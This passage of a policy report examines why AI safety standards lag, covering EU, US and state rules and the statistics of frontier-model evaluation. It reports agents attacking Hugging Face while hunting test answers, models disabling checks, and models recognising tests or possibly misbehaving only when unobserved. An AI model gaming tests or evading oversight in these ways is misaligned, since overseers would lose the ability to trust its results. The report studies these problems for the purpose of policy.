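| White House accord | each company pays its own auditor | yes | bad publicity | agrees dates with companies |

Both AI arrangements look more like early Responsible Care than like FINRA or INPO. The small number of frontier developers should help, since INPO also benefited from having few, similar members who could watch one another closely. The chemical association behind Responsible Care had a much more mixed membership.

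### Reasons to agree and reasons to hold back

Public concern and growing legal risk give AI companies strong reasons to agree on some common rules. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such claims give the companies a reason to want a standard they can point to in court.

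Some developers also seem to want relief from the pressure to race each other. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. If they mean it, each would accept a delay that also applied to the others. A sceptic would say that such statements are easy to make, and that a common rule from the leaders would benefit them by burdening the firms trying to catch up. A company could sincerely want slower development and also want that advantage.

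US competition law is an obstacle because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The classic case involved the boiler code. In 1971 an executive at a leading maker of boiler safety switches, who was also vice-chairman of an ASME committee, helped arrange an official ASME letter that cast doubt on a rival's product. His company's salesmen then used the letter to discourage the rival's customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable.

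Congress has since limited the damages that standards bodies face if they follow open and balanced procedures, but the companies taking part get no such protection. Three market leaders that wrote rules without Cohere or Meta would struggle to call their process open. An agreement on how to measure hacking ability would probably be legally safe, but a joint decision to delay new models would be much riskier because it would hold back supply, as cartels do. Government supervision, which the three companies originally wanted, would have given them some legal protection as well as credibility.

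Rivals outside the group are the other obstacle. If SAFA required a 30-day review, an outsider with a similar model could use that month to win customers. The founders could tolerate this while they were far ahead, but each outsider that caught up would give them more reason to leave. Meta and Nvidia have shown that they will sign only weaker terms, so expanding the group from three companies to six may require loosening its rules.

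Leading AI developers will probably agree first on a form for reporting incidents and on qualifications for auditors, which are easy for each company to adopt and don't rank its products. They are much less likely to agree on a common threshold that could stop a release unless a law or a very large customer backs it. Their conduct supports this forecast. They have let assessors into their offices and promised to hire auditors, but have given neither group the power to delay a model's release.

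## Whether governments can make AI standards binding

A government can forbid the sale of a model that fails a safety test, which would give testers a power that AI companies have so far withheld. The EU has come closest, since it can fine the developer of a frontier model or order the model off the European market, but it has no official standard for the tests that would justify either action. The US federal government has written a test with a threshold, but the test is secret and developers take part voluntarily.

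### Two sets of rules in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly regulates particular uses of AI. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, it bans some uses, such as social scoring, and treats others as high-risk. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, let people oversee the system, and make it appropriately accurate.

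The Act leaves details to harmonised standards, such as how accurate a CV-sorting program has to be and how to measure that accuracy. A provider that follows the standards gets the presumption of conformity, as with medical devices. The standards also affect who checks a system. A maker of high-risk facial recognition software may assess itself if it has fully followed harmonised standards or an official substitute. Otherwise it has to pay a notified body to do the assessment.

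A separate chapter of the Act, on general-purpose models, covers frontier models. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act doesn't identify those protocols, and the Commission's formal request for AI standards covers only high-risk systems. Even if all the requested standards were finished, developers would still have no European standard for testing whether a model can hack.

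### Why the European standards are late

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission first asked it for standards in 2023, before legislators had finished the AI Act, and revised the request in 2025 to match the final text. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the Official Journal had not yet listed any standards for the Act. The Commission said it was concerned about the delay and had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with it.

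A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. Under their checklist, tests had to be reproducible, the wording had to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the requirements had to concern the product rather than the competence of the company that made it.

The Commission also considered using an existing management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in 2023 for organisations that use or develop AI. It rejected the standard as a way to meet the Act's rules on quality management because the two texts have different aims and use "risk" differently. In ISO's management standards, risk broadly means uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives, while in the AI Act it means the probability and severity of harm. A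 company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well while its software rejected qualified job applicants. The FDA could use ISO 13485 more easily because a committee had written it specifically for medical devices and regulators.

If standards are late or inadequate, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity. In February the Commission had no plans to do so and preferred to fill the gap with guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

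European Union legislators postponed the rules for most high-risk AI systems, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites the delayed preparation of standards, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

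In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. That is fair as far as the standards are concerned, since the drafters got 16 more months for stand-alone systems but still have to settle the same disagreements. It is a little harsh on the regulation as a whole, which also bans AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

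### A committee whose members outsiders can't identify

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see who was writing the standards. The Commission replied that it did not know whom the experts worked for. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, a code of conduct forbids them to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. Working documents stay inside the organisations involved.

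The Commission disputes that industry dominates. According to a 2025 questionnaire it cites, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. But outsiders can't check the answers, and an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose those clients. To provide some balance, the EU gives consumer representatives an average of €1.37 million a year and trade union representatives €366,000 for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. The trade unions lead the committee's group on inclusiveness, and a small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management.

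The legal argument is about when a standard becomes law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public had an overriding interest in seeing them. The Commission accepts this for standards listed in the Official Journal, but argues that drafts and minutes can remain confidential because they have no legal effect. In April, the Ombudsman asked to meet officials to discuss whether they had any legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026).

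On 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the European Commission. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and would review the substance of their work before approving it. She still suggested several ways to make the process more open, and announced these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

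The Commission's position is legally coherent, but it means the public can comment on a draft only at the public enquiry stage, after most of the choices have been made. A reader who doesn't know which company proposed a weak test also has less reason to look closely at it. In the AES contest, everyone knew who had designed each cipher, and several of the best attacks came from rivals.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

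For frontier models, a code of practice stands in for the missing standards. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, with comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and other interested parties, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Developers that sign it agree to assess four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale hacking, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. They must write a safety framework, report to the Commission on each model, and normally bring in independent evaluators. They must also report serious incidents within set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

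OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. Developers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. No standards body approved it, so it is not a consensus standard. It is closer to a process standard than a test method, because each signatory chooses its own tests and decides how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore reach different conclusions about equally dangerous models.

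The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. It has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, which is the mildest use of its powers. The open letter that Uuk summarises asks it to be ready to use the others, which include evaluating models itself, imposing fines and removing models from the market. The letter also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they used. That figure determines whether the stricter rules apply automatically.

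### The US testing centre

The US government's testing centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST and works through voluntary agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

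Under these agreements, government staff can test a model before and after its release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, and the tests can take place in classified facilities. Few outside evaluators get such good access. But the results lead only to feedback and voluntary improvements, and NIST's announcement mentions no pass mark or standard for the tests.

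The centre has also had trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the centre still had no permanent head in November. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News (2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

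In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Some people hope the move will bring the centre more money and influence. Critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

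The centre has stopped publishing its research, which matters more for standards. Members of Congress began asking about this in August. Other laboratories can't copy or find mistakes in a method they haven't seen. NIST earned cryptographers' trust during the AES contest largely by publishing the entries, the criticism and the reasons for its decisions.

### A classified test of hacking ability

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs a small group of security agencies to build a classified benchmark for models' hacking ability. A model above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers can decline to take part. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework for these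 tests. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted the next day that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

The order does include a common test and a threshold, which the EU's code of practice lacks. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, although early access to a powerful model is valuable.

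The disputes over the secret cipher SKIPJACK and the NSA's random number generator strengthen the first objection. The hacking tasks have to stay secret, but the government could publish how it chooses them, how many attempts it allows and how it scores the results.

The Federation makes a more modest proposal, in which federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE or MIT, would check the evaluation standards and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. They could well find technical errors, though foreign governments and the public would still have to take the results on trust.

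### California, New York and Illinois

The binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

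SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but it does not name any particular standard. This requires little for now because few standards exist. If a standards body published a good test of hacking ability, companies would have to explain how they used it, and California would not need to amend the law.

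New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach from January 2027 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois too. The federal government may challenge these laws in court. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

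| Rule | What it asks of a developer | Standards it names | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | meet essential requirements, from December 2027 or August 2028 | harmonised standards, none listed by February 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | unspecified "standardised protocols", with a code of practice for now | the same |
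| Executive Order 14409 | give the government up to 30 days' early access, voluntarily | a classified benchmark | none |
| California's SB 53 | publish a framework and follow it, report incidents | national and international standards in general | $1 million per violation |

The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's. The developer in the earlier example gained $500 million by skipping tests, and only a fine above $1 billion would deter it. If its worldwide turnover is $30 billion, the EU could fine it up to $900 million, which is almost enough, and could also remove the model from the market. California's maximum for a single violation is about a thousandth of the $1 billion needed. SB 53 therefore relies mainly on publicity and on the lawsuits that might follow if a company broke its published promises.

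### Britain's plan and the international talks

Britain has chosen to advise AI companies rather than impose requirements on them. At the United Nations on 22 September, the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute (AISI) explained how it would contribute in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wants to work with companies and other governments to develop best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". AISI argues that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models, and that existing practices have not kept up.

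This is a sensible job for AISI, which has tested frontier models for three years and published an unflattering account of its own incident. In July, it and its partner institutes also finished their first joint guidance on evaluation at a meeting in Seoul, where they discussed problems with testing AI agents (AI Security Institute, 2026, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*). But companies don't have to follow good advice unless someone with power over them adopts it. The European Commission could do this most directly, by treating AISI's methods as the "state of the art" that the AI Act requires.

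Diplomacy has produced less detail. The joint statement of 21 September, from 21 countries and the EU, called for global oversight but included no test. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Since the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November, the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement, and its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is pursuing it through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk.

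In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he didn't describe any. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this. The incident channel is the most promising of these steps for standards, because the two governments can't use it for long without agreeing on what counts as an incident.

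### The law and the standard wait for each other

Legislators lack technical expertise, and technical details change, so they leave those details to standards bodies. A law written this way is hard to apply before the standards exist. Companies can't tell whether they comply, so they ask for a delay.

The drafters have reasons to wait too. Employers pay for the time of most experts on standards committees, and they will spend more on a standard that has legal force. The experts also need to know what the law requires. JTC 21 worked for about two years from a request that the Commission wrote before the Act was final. When the corrected request arrived in 2025, the original deadline for high-risk systems was only about a year away.

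In November 2025 the Commission proposed a solution that could have made the problem worse by rewarding companies for delaying standards. According to Pinsent Masons, December 2027 and August 2028 would have been the latest dates for the rules to start applying, and they could have applied earlier depending on when standards and guidance were ready. If compliance costs a provider €100,000 a month, an objection that held up the standards for three months could have saved it €300,000. This incentive was a flaw in the design even if no company would have acted on it. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the same objection delays only the provider's own preparations.

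Fixed deadlines work only if people believe they will hold, and the EU has already moved these once. The Commission could make them more credible by preparing common specifications now, in case the committee misses the new deadline. Companies that disliked the Commission's text would have a reason to finish their own. The medical device regulators discussed earlier could make a similar threat, though the FDA rarely carried it out.

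The circular dependence between laws and standards is worse for frontier models because nobody has requested a standard. The AI Act requires "standardised protocols", but the Commission hasn't requested any, perhaps because it doubts that the science is ready. SB 53 requires companies to provide information about standards but doesn't commission one. Drafters therefore have no formal task, and the laws have no definite standard to refer to.

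Massachusetts and Ohio set their own boiler rules before there was a national code, and the prospect of different rules in each state gave manufacturers a reason to support one. AI developers are starting to face the same problem with incident reports. After the same breach, a company could have five days to report under the EU's code of practice, 15 days under California's law and 72 hours under New York's, perhaps with a different definition of a serious incident in each. A common reporting form would save companies work, so incident reporting is where state laws are most likely to produce a standard.

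### Whether a law should name the tests

*Trust but Verify* argues for California's approach. Policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own methods, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to publish evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and the evidence helps legislators write better laws later. Ziosi and her co-authors include people who know the subject well but also have a stake in it. One has since moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, and another to Anthropic.

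The argument is strongest against putting a particular benchmark into a statute. If a 2024 law had named a set of hacking tasks, it would probably now require a test that is easy for every frontier model. Companies would still have to run it, and some might cite a pass as proof of safety. Legislatures are slow to correct such mistakes. Congress, for example, took 14 years to replace the steamboat law of 1838.

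But that example also counts against California's approach. The 1852 law that replaced the earlier one worked much better. It prescribed a water-pressure test that any inspector could repeat and that owners couldn't swap for an easier one.

SB 53 resembles the law of 1838 because it prescribes no test. Two companies could report hacking scores based on different numbers of attempts, even if both told the truth and followed their frameworks. A regulator could verify both reports and still not know which model was more dangerous. The Carnegie report says that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. The state can't rely on the federal centre for this while the centre has a small budget and does not share its results.

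Water pressure tested a boiler in 1890 much as it had in 1852, but AI tests don't stay useful that long, so it makes more sense for legislators to name the body that writes the tests than the tests themselves. That body could replace an outdated test within months, provided it published its methods and took no money from the developers. Executive Order 14409 already separates the rule from the test in this way, though it assigns the test to an agency that works in secret.

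Some requirements are stable enough to put into law now because they don't depend on which tasks evaluators use. A law could set the minimum access evaluators get to a model and require disclosure of the attempts, tools and safeguards behind every published score. California could require both without deciding how much hacking ability is too much. Outsiders could then begin to compare results published under disclosure laws, and a standards committee would have several years of those results to work from.

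## Whether AI safety can yet be measured well enough to standardise

A committee can standardise a test only if competent teams that apply it to the same model reach much the same verdict. Evaluators of frontier models don't reliably do so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed, among other risks, the danger that AI systems will take over AI research and speed it up beyond human control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and much other non-public data, so lack of access explains little of the disagreement.

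A verdict like this depends partly on scores and partly on what people take the scores to mean. The scores are the easier part.

### The margin on a score

Suppose a model solves 60% of 200 tasks. Sampling alone gives that score a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the model's success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 53% to 67%. If a second team writes its own 200 tasks of the same kind, the two scores could differ by as much as 10 points by chance.

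Suppose the true rate is 60% and a regulator treats 65% or higher as dangerous. Each team has roughly an 8% chance of measuring 65% or higher, so the two teams will disagree about one time in seven. If the true rate is 65%, they will disagree about half the time. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks, which is expensive if an expert needs days to write each one.

Evaluators also confuse two kinds of accuracy. NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) introduces NIST AI 800-3, which separates them. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions. If a model always solves the same 120 tasks in a test and always fails the other 80, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%, because every repeat gives the same score.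 The estimate of its generalised accuracy still has a margin of error of 7 points, because another 200 tasks might have been easier.

Most models fall between this extreme and pure luck. Let *B* be the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, and *W* the average variance between attempts at the same task. With *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the standard error is √(*W*/*kn*) for benchmark accuracy and √((*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*) for generalised accuracy. At a score of 60%, *B* and *W* add up to 0.24. If *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.08, the 95% margins for 200 tasks are:

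| | One attempt per task | Five attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±3.9 points | ±1.8 points |
| Generalised accuracy | ±6.8 points | ±5.8 points |

Extra attempts more than halve the margin of error for these 200 tasks but barely reduce it for the wider class of tasks. NIST found pairs of models that might differ significantly on a benchmark's own questions but not on the wider class. One model can therefore be better than another on the test without being proven better on anything else.

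NIST AI 800-3 also demonstrates the generalised linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. With data from 22 models on three benchmarks, it often gave narrower margins of error than plain averages, though it needs more assumptions. On one benchmark of science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. Hacking tasks that experts consider hard may likewise not be the ones that are hard for AI models.

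These formulas treat the tasks as a random sample from the class that matters. Tasks that engineers chose because a computer can mark them are not a random sample of real break-ins, and running more attempts will not correct for that.

### What the tasks stand for

Evaluators call the property they want to measure the "construct". A very precise test can still measure the wrong one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks that people had already identified, often with fixed prompts, and that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass rates. On a pure pass rate, a model that insults one user in a hundred gets the same score as one that helps one user in a hundred make poison. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason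 for the levels.

Pass rates also don't reflect how often a danger comes up. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. Their example is Claude 3 Haiku, an old model that refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Because hateful requests were also nearly three times as common, the model would answer one about once in 15,000 queries, compared with about once in 91,000 for self-harm. This adjustment is sensible for everyday harms but much less useful for biological weapons, where one answer to the wrong person could do enormous harm even if such requests are rare.

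Two good teams can easily measure different constructs without noticing. One might test whether a model knows how an attack works while the other tests whether it can carry one out, and both would call the result "hacking ability".

### Settings, luck and wording

Teams that use the same tasks may still put different amounts of effort into elicitation. AISI has found that success rates on hacking tasks rise when evaluators give the model a larger budget, according to the best-practice document that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July 2026. Teams may also be testing noticeably different versions of a model under one name, because hosting companies sometimes limit how much text a model can handle at once or compress it to save money.

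A faulty set-up can make a model perform worse without any obvious sign in the total score. The Network therefore advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps. This will catch many mistakes, but it also tempts an outside team to keep adjusting its set-up until it reproduces the score it was supposed to check.

Some of the variation is random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models, in which the same agent often got different results on the same task under identical conditions. Setting a model's randomness to zero doesn't remove the variation, partly because hosts process requests in batches. The Princeton researchers run every task five times to distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails different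 tasks each time, even if both score 70%. This matters to users, who can plan around failures they can predict.

A handful of runs can be badly misleading about dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate of nine in 43 runs for Claude Mythos 5. At that rate, a team that stopped after three independent runs would have a 49% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

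Small changes in wording have similar effects. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites evidence that leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5–20% of the time after minor changes in how the prompt is written. A standard could fix the wording, but developers would then train on it. A better standard would require testers to use several versions of each prompt and report the spread of results.

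### Leaks, shortcuts and models that recognise a test

If a model has trained on the answers to a tenth of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 64%. A second team that tests it on fresh tasks gets 60%. The four-point difference is smaller than the sampling margin, so neither team would notice the leak from the scores alone.

Models also find shortcuts. The Network lists several, such as searching for the answers online and disabling the checks that a program is supposed to pass. It recommends cutting off the internet where the task allows, sealing the test environment, and scanning transcripts for cheating. Evaluators then have to decide how to score any cheating they find. If a model breaks out of a hacking test and steals the answers, one team might mark the task as failed, while another might consider it the model's most impressive hack. This question matters in practice, since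 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while looking for clues to test answers.

Evaluators also make marking mistakes. The Princeton group found errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident.

Test recognition is the hardest of these problems, because it can change the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity and scores each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected something it did. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

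Anthropic largely left out how recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, as cheema points out. Suppose auditors see misconduct in 1% of transcripts. If the model recognises a test in 43% of them and behaves perfectly in those, its rate in the other 57% is about 1.8%, which is worse but not drastically so. But a model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it could score zero and still be dangerous. Audits can also overstate misconduct, because a model may treat the people in a scenario worse if it thinks they are fictional.

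Evaluators can't rely on discarding the transcripts in which a model mentions a test. As the Network notes, a model may recognise a test without saying so, and researchers are still working out how to measure that. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use would help, but only the developer has enough records of ordinary use to do it.

### What evaluators have agreed

Government bodies have agreed on a fair amount in the past year, nearly all of it about automated tests. In December 2025 members of the Network met researchers and company representatives in San Diego. On 30 January 2026 NIST released a draft of its guidelines on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers how to choose and run a benchmark and how to analyse and report the results. Two weeks after the draft's release, the Network published a list of key practices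 and open questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the list as a "preliminary consensus". The July best-practice document builds on this work and still linked to the January draft of AI 800-2.

Much of the agreed advice is what a careful laboratory would do anyway. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure before they start, run several trials of each task, and keep full logs with the exact version of the model. If an AI model marks the answers, they should check a sample of its marks against human judgement. An outsider could not check a reported score without these steps.

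A third NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2, 2026), takes a broader approach to test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. An organisation works through four stages to assemble its own set of "events" that produce data on whatever it cares about. This suits a hospital or a bank that wants to know whether a system works for its own purposes, but not a regulator that wants to compare models.

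The July document leaves out red-teaming (attempts to get past a model's safeguards), tests of agents and behaviour, tests that need expert judges, and studies of whether a model makes people more capable. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret results. For agents, it refers readers to other guidance, including AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR.

The exclusions matter because they cover most of the tests behind this year's serious safety decisions. Agents carried out all the summer's attacks. For biological weapons, the main question is whether a model makes people more capable, and for loss of control it is how a model tends to behave. METR and Anthropic's disagreement over the July models was about interpretation. Two teams could follow the document exactly, get the same score, and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

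The document also leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. A standard would have to specify this, because small evaluators can't afford as many runs as rich developers.

### Hacking ability

Hacking is the easiest of the three main domains to measure. In a typical exercise, the model must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and a computer can check whether it retrieved the right data. A single success is also enough to show that the model can do the task, without any statistics.

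A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence than a success, because more time, better tools or another prompt might have worked. A standard could address much of this problem by requiring success rates at several budgets. If a model solves 20% of tasks at $10 each and 60% at $1,000 each, readers learn more from the two figures together than from either alone. Teams with different budgets can also check whether their results fit the same curve.

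The remaining problem is that the targets are artificial. Simulated networks often have no staff watching for intruders, so a high score may overstate what a model could do to a well-run bank. It may also understate the danger to a neglected server. Evaluators could agree on a method without solving this problem if they described the targets carefully.

### Biological risk

Scores are harder to interpret in biology because nobody can ethically test the outcome that matters. Evaluators use substitute tests, which have given conflicting results. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. That summer the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted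 laboratory work similar to the steps for making a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

A team that relied on the written test would have raised the alarm in 2025, while one that relied on the trial probably wouldn't have. Both results could be right, because knowing how to fix an experiment is different from having the manual skill to do it. But only about nine people finished the trial, so it could have missed a substantial benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's. Because such trials last weeks and take months to publish, developers have usually replaced the tested models by the time the results appear.

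Safeguards add a further source of error. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. An assessment that assumed the filters were working would have been wrong throughout that time, however well the evaluators had tested the model.

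Biologists could standardise question sets fairly soon, and perhaps the design of the trials. But they would have to keep many of the questions secret, and they have no agreed way to convert question scores or trial results into a probability of an attack.

### Misaligned behaviour

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic used eight claims, rather than a score, to argue that this risk was low. Two of these claims are that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. Some of the evidence comes from experience with earlier models.

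In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

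METR and Anthropic therefore reached the same verdict for different reasons, so their agreement might not last. A more capable model would remove METR's main reason for thinking the risk is low, while Anthropic could repeat most of its argument unchanged.

The reviewers' judgement also depended on what they had access to. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report made Jurkovic and colleagues think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A competent team that read only the public version might well have been more reassured. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

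METR and Anthropic had already disagreed in May, when METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic has since changed its threshold for automated research, so its February and August verdicts are based on somewhat different thresholds.

| | Hacking ability | Biological risk | Misaligned behaviour |
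|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators look for | the model breaks into a test system | the model makes people more capable | the model acts against its developer's intentions |
| Can a computer check it? | usually | written answers only | only for misconduct that someone thought to look for |
| Main source of disagreement | budgets and artificial targets | written tests and laboratory trials conflict | test recognition, and no agreed definition of the hazard |
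| Covered by the Network's July document? | automated questions, but not agents | question sets, but not trials with people | no |
| Ready for a common test method? | largely | partly | no |

### The case for certification

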